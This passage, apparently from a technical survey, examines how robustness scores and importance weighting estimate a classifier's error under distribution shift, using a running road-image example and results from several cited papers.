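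We can use one of their formulas to see how loose this limit is. Suppose the inputs have a standard normal distribution and the loss is the squared error. Let $a$ be the distance between the model's coefficients and the true ones, $b$ the model's sensitivity to directions that should not matter, and $\epsilon$ the size of the largest shift. The worst-case loss is

$$a^2 + \epsilon^2 b^2 + 2\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,ab$$

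and a short calculation gives $a^2 + \epsilon^2 b^2$ for the worst common shift. With $a = b = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the expected loss is 0.25 before the shift and 0.29 after it, while the worst-case loss is 0.45. The extra term appears because the worst change to an input pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. A common shift makes the error larger for some inputs and smaller for others.

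The proof applies when the whole distribution moves without changing shape. It doesn't cover every distribution whose mean is close to the old one, since two distributions can have the same mean but very different mixes of cases.

### When the mix changes as well

Now suppose the shift also changes how common each kind of case is. If the new mix retains a share $s$ of the original population, the density ratio $w$ is at most $1/s$. Write $M(x)$ for the largest loss in the neighbourhood of $x$. For a loss that is never negative,

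$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] \le \mathbb{E}_P[w \cdot M(x)] \le \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[M(x)]$$

The guarantee is now the worst-case loss divided by $s$. For the half-night mix of road images, $s$ is 0.02, so the limit is 10% / 0.02 = 500%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this limit is no use to the operator. The original guarantee fails for this mix because the expected loss is 11%, above the worst-case score of 10%, even if every image stays as recorded.

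The weaker limit is still useful for milder changes. It is 12.5% for a mix that retains 80% of the population and 20% for one that retains half. The worst-case score alone can't give a tighter limit, because a mix that keeps all 1,000 failing images and 4,000 of the others retains half the population and has a worst-case loss of exactly 20%.

Separate scores for each kind of case give a much better limit. Suppose the 1,000 failing images consist of 45 of the 100 night images and 955 of the 9,900 day images. The worst-case loss is then 45% at night and 9.6% by day, so under the half-night mix the expected loss is at most 27.3%, whatever the tilt and brightness. To calculate this, the tester has to know in advance that night images matter, and the 45% is estimated from only 100 images. If the shift includes images outside every neighbourhood, such as snow scenes when the test set has none,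 even separate scores give no limit.

### The q-norm

Even when the guarantee holds, it may be far above the actual average loss. Several researchers have therefore proposed scores between the average and the maximum. These scores all need an assumption about the distribution $\mu(x)$ of variations within each neighbourhood.

The family proposed by Rice and colleagues raises the loss to a power $q$ before averaging, then takes the $q$-th root:

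$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu(x)}\left[\text{loss}(f(x'), y)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

The tester calculates this for each input and averages over inputs. With $q = 1$ it is the ordinary average over variations. As $q$ grows, high losses dominate and the score approaches the maximum loss, ignoring variations that have zero probability under $\mu$. With the 0/1 loss, if the model fails on a fraction $p$ of an image's neighbourhood, the image's score is $p^{1/q}$. If $p$ is 1%, the score is 0.01 for $q = 1$, 0.63 for $q = 10$ and 0.95 for $q = 100$.

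Random draws give a poor estimate of this score when $q$ is large. Suppose the loss is 10 on one variation in 10,000 and 0.1 on the rest. The true score for $q = 10$ is about 4, and almost all of it comes from the rare variation. With 500 random draws, the tester has a 95% chance of missing that variation and reporting 0.1.

Rice and colleagues instead use *path sampling*, which moves gradually from ordinary random variations to ones with high losses. For each power $t$ between 0 and $q$, let $p_t$ be the distribution that weights every variation by its loss to the power $t$. They show that

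$$\log(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_t}[\log \text{loss}(f(x'), y)]\,dt$$

The estimate is therefore simple to calculate. The tester raises $t$ from 0 to $q$ in small steps, draws a variation from $p_t$ at each step, and takes the geometric mean of the losses of these variations.

To draw from $p_t$, the method proposes a small change to the current variation, such as a slightly different angle. If $\mu$ is uniform, it always accepts a change that raises the loss, and it accepts one that lowers the loss with probability $(\text{new loss}/\text{old loss})^t$. So it accepts every change at $t = 0$, but at $t = 10$ it accepts a change that halves the loss only about once in 1,000 times.

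For the flips, rotations, rescaling and crops of CIFAR-10 images described earlier, the two methods gave these estimates:

| Training | Estimate from | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random draws | 0.45 | 2.27 | 3.69 | 3.87 | 5.63 |
| Ordinary | Path sampling | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| On random transformations | Random draws | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 2.02 |
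| On random transformations | Path sampling | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The comparison somewhat favours path sampling. Both methods used 500 samples per image, but path sampling took 20 steps to produce each one, so it ran the model far more often. In another test, with pixel noise, Rice and colleagues gave both methods the same number of iterations, and path sampling still produced a much higher estimate for $q = 100$.

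The choice of $q$ can also change which model looks better. Under pixel noise with $q = 10$, a CIFAR-10 model trained on random noise scored 0.55 and a model trained against an attacker scored 0.73. With $q = 100$ the order reversed, and the first model scored 1.49 and the second 0.74. It is hard to say which $q$ an operator should care about, since $q$ doesn't correspond to anything she can observe.

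### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a parameter that is easier to interpret. Under *probabilistic robustness*, an image counts as a failure only if the model gets more than a fraction $\rho$ of its variations wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\Pr_{x' \sim \mu(x)}[f(x') \neq y] > \rho\right\}\right]$$

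The inner bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. As before, the model gets 782 road images right as recorded but wrong in at least one variation. If it fails on 1% of each image's variations, none of these images counts as a failure at $\rho$ = 5%, and the score is 2.18%. If it fails on half of each image's variations, they all count and the score is 10%, the same as the worst-case loss.

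Robey and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by up to 8 units on the 255-unit scale. The table shows accuracies, so the last column is the share of images on which the model is right for at least 99% of random changes. The attack is a gradient search.

| Training | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack | Right on at least 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
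| Against gradient attacks (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Ranking all the tested models by worst-case accuracy would put the one trained for probabilistic robustness last, because it was the least accurate under attack, even though it was the most accurate by the 99% measure.

Unlike the $q$-norm, this score gives a simple limit on expected loss. If a share $A$ of images count as failures, the model may get every variation of those images wrong, but it gets at most a fraction $\rho$ of the other images' variations wrong. The average error under $\mu$ is therefore at most $A + (1-A)\rho$. For the last model in the table, $A$ is 11.4% at $\rho$ = 1%, so the limit is 12.3%. The measured error under random noise was 6.2%. The loss under attack was 99.3%, which implies a limit too high to be of much use.

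The limit also remains useful if the forecast is moderately wrong. If no variation is more than five times as common in use as it is under $\mu$, the tolerated images fail at most 5% of the time, and the limit rises only to 15.9%. This still assumes that the mix of images stays the same.

With a graded loss, the score for each image is the smallest number that its loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of variations. The score doesn't depend on how bad the tolerated failures are. If an aircraft's position is out by 10 kilometres on 0.5% of camera angles, the score at $\rho$ = 1% is the same as if it were out by 2 kilometres on those angles. Robey and colleagues train with a different quantity, the *conditional value at risk*, which for a continuous loss is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of variations. It is never lower than the probabilistic score, and it reflects the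 size of the worst errors.

Estimating small failing fractions takes many model runs. With 100 random draws and a threshold of $\rho$ = 1%, an image passes if at most one draw fails, so an image whose true failure rate is 2% passes about 40% of the time. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) report the fraction for each image instead of applying a threshold. They found that an estimate from random draws needed around 10,000 draws per image to converge, even for small networks.

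Their alternative is a formula that treats the model as linear near the image. For two classes and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the noise on which the answer stays the same is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\|u\|}\right)$$

where $c$ is the margin, $u$ is its gradient, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 2, a gradient of length 4 and $\sigma$ = 0.25, the share is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. The approximation gets worse as the neighbourhood grows or the model becomes more curved. It would probably fail for rotations of up to 30 degrees, where Engstrom and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss.

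### Without a known distribution of variations

A tester may be unable to justify any particular $\mu$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore take the lowest average accuracy over a whole set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible distributions:

$$\inf_{\mu \in \mathcal{D}} \Pr_{x' \sim \mu(x)}[f(x') = y]$$

This score, NPPR, is at most the accuracy under each distribution in $\mathcal{D}$ and at least the worst-case accuracy. The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ determines where it falls between these bounds. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains every distribution, it includes one that puts all its weight on a failing variation whenever an input has one, so NPPR equals the worst-case accuracy.

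In practice, Wang and colleagues use mixtures of a few normal distributions. They train a small network to choose the mixture that makes the classifier fail most often, then add noise drawn from that mixture to test images and measure accuracy. In the main experiment, they tested four classifiers on each of three image datasets and allowed changes of up to 16 units per pixel value. On images that the classifiers got right without noise, accuracy was 83% to 97% under uniform noise, 52% to 87% under the learned noise, and at most 0.02% under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

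The estimate is conservative, as Wang and colleagues call it, only if training finds the worst distribution in the set, and some of their results show that it doesn't. Noise that can depend on the image should do at least as much damage as independent noise, which is a special case of it. Yet one CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 84% under image-dependent noise and 73% under independent noise. Its accuracy was 65% under noise that depended only on the correct label, and 76% under the noise used in the main experiment, which depended on both image and label. The main estimate for this classifier was therefore at least 11 points above the true minimum for that kind of noise.

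The $q$-norm, probabilistic robustness and NPPR all replace the maximum inside each neighbourhood, but they still average over the original inputs. Night images make up only 1% of those inputs, so none of these scores estimates the average loss when half the images are night images.

### When an attack can stand in for random noise

Estimating the error under random noise takes many runs, so testers sometimes run an attack and treat its success rate as a cautious substitute. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tests whether the failures that attacks find are typical of noise of the same size. He takes the direction $v$ in which an attack changed an image, adds random noise to a push of strength $\kappa$ along it, and rescales the result to the size of the attack:

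$$\eta = \Pi_r(\kappa v + z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\Pi_r$ does the rescaling. The change is pure noise at $\kappa = 0$ and approaches the attack as $\kappa$ grows. The share of these changes that cause an error shows how broad the failure is. His reference point for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of pixel values, which is about 20 for ImageNet. The random part $z$ has a length of nearly 400 there, so a push of that size is small by comparison.

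He tested 2,000 ImageNet images. For ResNet-50, with changes of up to 8 units per pixel value, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Errors at the reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 20 steps (PGD) | 100% | 3.1% |
| Gradient attack, one step (FGSM) | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% |

The 20-step attack always succeeded, but the failures it found were so narrow that adding noise nearly always removed them. The one-step attack, which researchers usually consider weak, found broader failures. Even the noisy attack, which Rossolini designed to find broad failures, left a large gap between the two columns. In a separate test, he sampled up to 700,000 random changes per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. The error rate was still well below that of the attacks, except when large changes were allowed.

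A high success rate doesn't mean that random noise will often cause errors. When the push was weak, the images that still failed were mostly ones the model had low confidence on to begin with. This suggests that confidence may be a useful warning sign for noise, even though it is unreliable against attackers.

This gap is specific to changes with many independent settings. For the rotations and translations that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the worst case was also much worse than the average, but failures weren't rare.

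### Robustness tests and real shifts

Testers often hope that models which do well on a robustness test will also do well on new data, which is weaker than a guarantee. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) checked this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The conditions included *synthetic* shifts, in which researchers alter existing images with noise, blur, simulated weather or attacks, and *natural* shifts, which use unaltered photographs from other sources. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set.

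More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They took 78 models with standard training and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original test. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it exceeds this prediction:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f))$$

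A training method can improve this number while making the model less accurate on both tests, so they also report *relative robustness*, which is how much the method changes the model's accuracy on the shifted data.

For models with standard training, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and synthetic tests added little. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to gradient attacks. No single synthetic test was a consistent predictor across the natural shifts, although changes in brightness and blur did better than most. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

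This doesn't contradict the guarantee for shifts within neighbourhoods, because the images in ImageNetV2 are new photographs, not small variations of the old ones.

Robustness carried over better where the real shift resembled the test. On the worst video frames from Shankar and colleagues' test sets, models trained against pixel noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But they were still less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, with relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. One model trained against an attacker succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7.

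These correlations are weaker evidence against worst-case search over natural variations than they may seem. The corruption score is an average over many fixed changes, and the gradient attack searched only over pixel noise, so neither was a search over rotations, lighting or nearby frames. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varied by only about 3 points between models, which left little variation for any test to predict. The models are from 2020 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current ones. The 2026 experiments by Rossolini and by Wang and colleagues don't show whether they do, because they used artificial pixel changes and no natural shifts.

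### Too pessimistic, or looking in the wrong place

Worst-case scores may be too pessimistic. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare variations cause most of the damage, and they prove a version of this for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes. If the classifier is allowed to fail on a fixed nonzero share of the neighbourhood, however small, the accuracy lost by making it robust shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions $d$ grows, but this loss doesn't shrink if the classifier must never fail. This happens because an attacker can push an image the full distance $\epsilon$ towards the boundary between the classes, while a random push of the same length typically moves it only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, that is less than 2% of $\epsilon$.

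The argument is convincing for sensor noise but much less so for rotations, which have one dimension. A variation that is rare overall can also be common for a particular user. A camera mounted 7 degrees off level tilts every picture by 7 degrees, so if the model fails on many images at that angle, it will fail often for that user, even though 7 degrees is a small part of the tested range.

The other reading is that worst-case scores miss the shifts that matter. ImageNetV2 and the half-night mix are examples, and searching each neighbourhood more thoroughly wouldn't help with either. Both readings can be true, because the first is about variations within a neighbourhood and the second is about which inputs the tester starts from. The same 10% can be far above the error that slightly tilted cameras cause and below the error under a half-night mix.

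This can lead a tester to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second road-image classifier gets 3% of night images and 3% of day images wrong, and has a worst-case loss of 14%. On the original test set, the first classifier looks better by both measures, with an average error of 2.18% and a worst-case loss of 10%. If half the images in use show the road at night, the first classifier's error on all the images as recorded rises to 11%, while the second's stays at 3%.

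## Why expected loss under a down-sampled distribution is hard to estimate

The 11% error for the first classifier under the half-night mix is exact only if its night and day error rates are exact, and a tester has only estimates of them. The night images contribute 10 of the 11 points, and that contribution is estimated from 100 images, of which the classifier got 20 wrong. A different 100 night images could plausibly have produced 12 errors or 28, which would have given an overall error of 7% or 15%.

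### Reweighting and its conditions

The identity behind the density-ratio weights comes from writing the expected loss under $Q$ as a sum over cases, then multiplying and dividing each term by the probability of the case under $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\text{loss}(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P[w \cdot \text{loss}]$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting or importance sampling. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, trace it to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate how often nuclear particles get through a shield. The physicists could choose $P$ to make their estimate precise, but a tester with a finished test set cannot change $P$.

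The division only works if $P$ gives some probability to every case that can occur under $Q$. The tester also has to know the weights. She can rarely compare how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs, because she doesn't have the answers for images in use. But if the relation between input and correct answer is the same under both distributions, an assumption called *covariate shift*, the ratio reduces to $Q(x)/P(x)$, and she can work it out from the inputs alone. If she weights only by night and day, the conditional risk, which is the average loss within each of those two groups, has to be the same under both distributions.

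### What 100 night images can show

Even when all these conditions hold, the estimate can be poor. Suppose the tester matches the half-night mix by discarding images, which leaves 100 night images and 100 day images. The standard error of the night error rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100}$, or 4 points, and that of the day rate is 1.4 points. Each rate counts for half of the average, so the standard error of the average is

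$$\sqrt{(0.5 \times 4)^2 + (0.5 \times 1.4)^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so her result is 11% give or take 4.2 points.

To avoid wasting 9,800 labelled images, she might keep all 10,000 and weight each night image by 50 and each day image by 0.505. The standard error of the day rate then falls to 0.14 points, but the night rate's stays at 4 points, so the estimate is 11% give or take 3.9 points. The extra 9,800 images reduce the margin of error by about 0.3 points.

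Testers often summarise a weighted sample by its *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{100 \times 50^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.505^2} \approx 396$$

This figure is too high here. A random sample of 396 images from use would give an 11% error rate to within 3.1 points, while the weighted estimate is accurate only to within 3.9 points, which a random sample of about 245 images would match. The formula uses only the weights, but in this example the losses vary most among the images with the largest weights. Elvira and Martino point out that the formula's derivation depends on assumptions that rarely hold.

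The tester needs about 1,540 night images to get the error down to 1 point. Only 1% of images drawn as before show the road at night, so she would have to draw and label about 154,000 in total.

### How the required sample grows with the shift

For any shift, the variance of the weighted average over $N$ test cases is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2 \cdot \text{loss}^2] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}]^2\right)$$

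so a few cases with large weights and large losses can dominate it. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, describe the difficulty of a shift by its mean squared weight, $\rho = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. The effective sample size is about $N/\rho$. For any loss between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most $\rho/N$, provided the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. For the road images $\rho$ is about 25, which gives a typical error of at most 5 points. The actual standard error of 2 points is well inside the bound.

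For a down-sampled distribution, the retained share $s$ limits how far the effective sample size can fall. No weight exceeds $1/s$, so $\rho$, which is also the average weight under $Q$, cannot exceed $1/s$ either. The effective sample size is therefore at least about $sN$, the number of cases the tester would have had left if she had discarded the rest.

A second measure of difficulty is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the shifted distribution:

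$$D(Q \| P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$$

The divergence $D$ is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that roughly $\exp(D)$ cases are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, if $\log w$ stays fairly close to its average under $Q$.

Small changes in many features can together make this number very large. Suppose the inputs have independent, normally distributed features, and the shift moves the mean of each by one standard deviation. Each feature then adds 1/2 to the divergence $D$. With 10 features, $D$ is 5 and the required sample is about $\exp(5)$, or 150 cases. With 20 features, $D$ is 10 and the required sample is about $\exp(10)$, or 22,000 cases.

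The mean squared weight gives much larger numbers for the same shifts, 22,000 with 10 features and 485 million with 20. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance often overstates the sample needed, because a few enormous weights that almost never turn up can dominate it. But the theorem's threshold for the 20-feature shift, 22,000 cases, is too low. In half of the shifted population, the features add up to more than 20, which happens in only about one in 260,000 draws from $P$. A tester with 22,000 cases would therefore probably have none from that half. This is consistent with the theorem, because the threshold is only accurate up to a factor that depends on how much $\log w$ varies. With 20 features that factor is around 90, so the safe number is closer to 2 million.

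The rule does not help with the road images. There, $\exp(D)$ is only about 5 because $\log w$ takes two very different values and its average represents neither well.

The mean squared weight can be infinite, for example when a normally distributed feature has at least twice the variance in use that it has in the test data. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes that still apply in such cases and proposes an effective sample size based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. He notes that the mean squared weight gives the sharper result when it is finite, as it always is for a down-sampled distribution. For the road images, his alternative gives an effective sample size of about 2,000, which is further from 245 than the usual formula's result.

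### Why a bad estimate can look precise

With importance weighting, a tester may not notice from her error bars that her sample is too small, although she normally would. This is because she calculates the error bars from the same sample, and the cases missing from it are the ones with large weights.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with coin tosses. They count heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity they estimate is always 1, so they know the right answer. For samples of up to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a misleading measure of the actual error. They also prove that a test that accepts an estimate as reliable once its estimated variance is small will, with high probability, accept one by a sample size that doesn't depend on the shift.

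They suggest measuring the heaviest case's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if this share is below, say, 1%. One night image holds 0.5% of the total weight, so the road images would pass, even though the estimate is still uncertain by 4 points.

The discussion so far takes the sampling distribution as given. In *Beyond exponential tilting* (October 2026), Li, Reimann and colleagues ask how much a better choice would help when the cases of interest are rare. If an event has probability $p$, the cases where it happens diverge from ordinary cases by $-\log p$, so direct sampling needs about $1/p$ draws. With many fewer, the estimate is very likely to be far below $p$. In one of their examples, a simulated random system, the event has a probability of about 4 in $10^{22}$, so direct sampling is infeasible.

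The standard remedy is to centre the sampling on the most likely way for the event to happen. This provably still needs more samples as the event gets rarer, ten times as many for every hundredfold reduction in the noise that drives the system. The mean squared weight and the Kullback-Leibler divergence give the same rate of growth here, unlike in the 20-feature example. With a sampler that also follows the curved boundary of the event, a bounded number of samples is enough however rare the event becomes.

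These results require a mathematical model of the inputs that can produce new cases on demand, a smooth boundary, and a single most likely route to the event. A tester with a simulator might come close to these conditions. Someone with a folder of road photographs can't use the method directly, but can still choose which photographs to collect next.

### Kinds of case that the test data lack

Suppose 10% of the images in use show snow, which $P$ never produces, while the other 90% follow the half-night mix. The model could get every snow image right or every one wrong, so its expected loss is between 0.9 × 11% = 9.9% and 9.9% + 10% = 19.9%. More images from $P$ would make both bounds more precise, but the gap between them would stay at 10 percentage points.

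The weights may not reveal that an estimate is bad. If the test set contained 9,900 day images and no night images, every image would get the same weight. The effective sample size would be 9,900, the largest possible, but the estimate would be 2% when the true value is 11%. Elvira and Martino therefore treat a low effective sample size as a sign of a problem, but don't take a high one as proof that the estimate is good.

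A type of scene can be missing from a test set by chance, or because the distribution the test set was drawn from doesn't contain it. If 1% of images show the road at night, a test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and drawing more images would soon fix that. But drawing more images from a dataset collected in summer won't add any snow. Unlabelled images from deployment can help the tester tell the two cases apart, since she can look through them for scenes unlike any in her test set.

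### An uncertain mix and estimated weights

The half-night mix is a forecast that may be wrong. In the road example, the expected loss is 2% plus 18 percentage points times the night share. If the tester knows only that the night share will be between 30% and 70%, the expected loss is between 7.4% and 14.6%, even if the two error rates are exact. This uncertainty is about as large as the sampling error from 100 night images.

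Uncertainty about the share of night images is much easier to reduce, because counting night images doesn't require labels for the road signs. A random sample of 400 unlabelled images from use would give the night share to within 5 points, and so the expected loss to within 0.9 points. If no such sample exists, the tester can instead find the highest expected loss across a plausible set of distributions, but this doesn't estimate the expected loss in use.

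The weights are harder to estimate when many features shift together. A common approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish test images from images in use. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability $c$ of coming from use, the estimated weight is $c/(1-c)$. For a night image the correct probability is 0.98, which gives a weight of about 50. An output of 0.97 would give a weight of about 32, and 0.99 would give 99. Small errors in a probability close to 1 therefore cause large errors in the largest weights, which affect the estimate most.

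One way to reduce the problem is to estimate weights only for a few groups that seem relevant to the loss, such as night and day, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes in its overview of methods. This works if the tester has picked the right groups. Another way is to assume *label shift*, in which class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same as before, so the weights depend only on the class. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) estimates these weights in three stages, refining a rough initial guess.

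A third approach combines the weights with a prediction $\hat m(x)$ of the conditional risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat m(x)] + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\hat w(x)\,(\text{loss} - \hat m(x))\right]$$

The first term averages the predicted loss over unlabelled cases seen in use, and the second corrects that average using labelled test cases. The correction averages to zero if the predictions are exact, whatever the weights are, and it cancels the prediction errors on average if the weights are exact.

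When the estimated weight and the predicted loss are both slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. Suppose the tester estimates a night weight of 40 instead of 50. Simple weighting then gives the night images a contribution of 8% instead of 10%. If she also predicts a night loss of 18% instead of 20%, the combined estimate is 9% plus a correction of 0.01 × 40 × 2% = 0.8%, or 9.8%. The bias falls from 2 points to 0.2. However, she still needs labelled night images to predict the losses, and she has only 100.

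Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this kind of estimate to data with *selective labels*, where past decisions determined which outcomes were observed. For instance, a hospital has test results only for the patients it tested. In experiments on intensive-care records, their estimate followed the true loss more closely than methods that corrected for only distribution shift or only selective labels, and more closely than methods that combined standard corrections for both. They assume that the recorded features account for which outcomes were observed.

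### Why unlabelled cases can't settle the question alone

Labelled images from deployment would make most of these corrections unnecessary, but often there are none. A tester with a million unlabelled images from deployment may still be unable to work out the error rate.

Suppose a hospital model reports disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the test data, 10% of patients are ill, and a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. The model gets 10% of cases wrong on this data. At a new hospital, half of all scans show a shadow, compared with 18% in the test data.

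If this is label shift, more patients are ill, but ill patients look the same as they did before. Half of the new patients are then ill, and the error is still 10%. If it is covariate shift, a patient with a shadow still has a 50% chance of being ill. The model is then wrong about half of the patients with shadows and about 1% of the others, so its error is 25.6%. The scans look the same under both explanations, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal which is right.

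Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Even someone who knows the labelled test distribution and the distribution of inputs in use perfectly can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only if their assumptions about the shift determine how inputs relate to correct answers there. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. The paper gives an example like the one above, in which any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift.

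*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that return a set of possible answers, which should include the right one with a stated probability in every class. Guarantees become possible again under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the joint density ratio of inputs and answers. If down-sampling is the only change, knowing the share of data retained gives such a limit.

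### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods still predict accuracy from unlabelled cases, but each relies on an assumption that the tester can't fully check. Most use the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of labelled test images, with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence on unlabelled images from deployment is 85%. The simplest prediction is that it will be right on 85% of the unlabelled images. This assumes the model is *calibrated* on them, meaning its average confidence matches its accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues) found that such predictions tend to be too optimistic. It proposed the *difference of confidences*, which subtracts the 9-point drop in confidence from the known accuracy and predicts 81%. This method assumes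 the model is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

*Average thresholded confidence*, proposed by Garg and colleagues, starts from the model's 90% accuracy on the test images and finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If that level is 0.7 and 78% of the images seen in use exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 78%. The prediction assumes that the same threshold still works after the shift. The same model and unlabelled images have now produced three predictions, from 78% to 85%.

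Other methods use different evidence:

- *Disagreement* methods train a second copy of the model and take the rate at which the copies disagree as the error rate. They miss mistakes that both copies make.
- *Transport* methods compare the model's predictions with the class proportions in the training data. If the model calls 30% of images trucks and only 10% really are, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong. This assumes that the class proportions haven't changed.
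- Learned evaluators, which *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes, take many datasets with known accuracies, summarise how each one differs from the training data, and fit a model that predicts accuracy from the summary. A new shift has to resemble the earlier ones.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared most of these kinds of methods on 18 groups of shifted image datasets in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. Their own method, FRAP, also uses a general image model trained on a wide range of data. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true error rates, in percentage points, for all 18 groups and for three of them. FMoW is a set of satellite images.

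| Method | All 18 groups | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 | 25.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| Transport, with a threshold | 6.7 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
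| FRAP, with the image model CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The best method varies by dataset, as we would expect from the impossibility result. The two methods with the lowest average gaps were among the worst on handwritten digits, where plain confidence was almost exact. A tester without labels can't tell which row applies to her data. Even the best average gap, 6.5 points, is too large for the road example, where the test error and the half-night error differ by only 8.8 points.

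The contribution of the outside model is also unclear. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with random predictions, the average gap rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly smaller than the gap for average thresholded confidence. Much of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from its other parts.

Transport methods did well in a different setting in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). The transport estimate's error mostly stayed below 10 points and didn't clearly grow as the detector's predictions drifted, while average confidence was more sensitive. The transport method uses the class proportions in the training data as a fixed reference, which makes it stable but could be a weakness if a down-sampled distribution changes those proportions.

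Down-sampling causes a particular problem for confidence methods because a model can look well calibrated on the original test set but be overconfident on the images that down-sampling makes more common. Suppose the road-image model has an average confidence of 98% by day, when it is right 98% of the time, and 90% at night, when it is right only 80% of the time. The original test set is mostly day images, so the model's average confidence there is 97.9% and its accuracy is 97.8%, which is almost perfect calibration. Under the half-night mix, its average confidence is 94%. The average-confidence and difference-of-confidences methods both predict an error of about 6%, but the true error is 11%.

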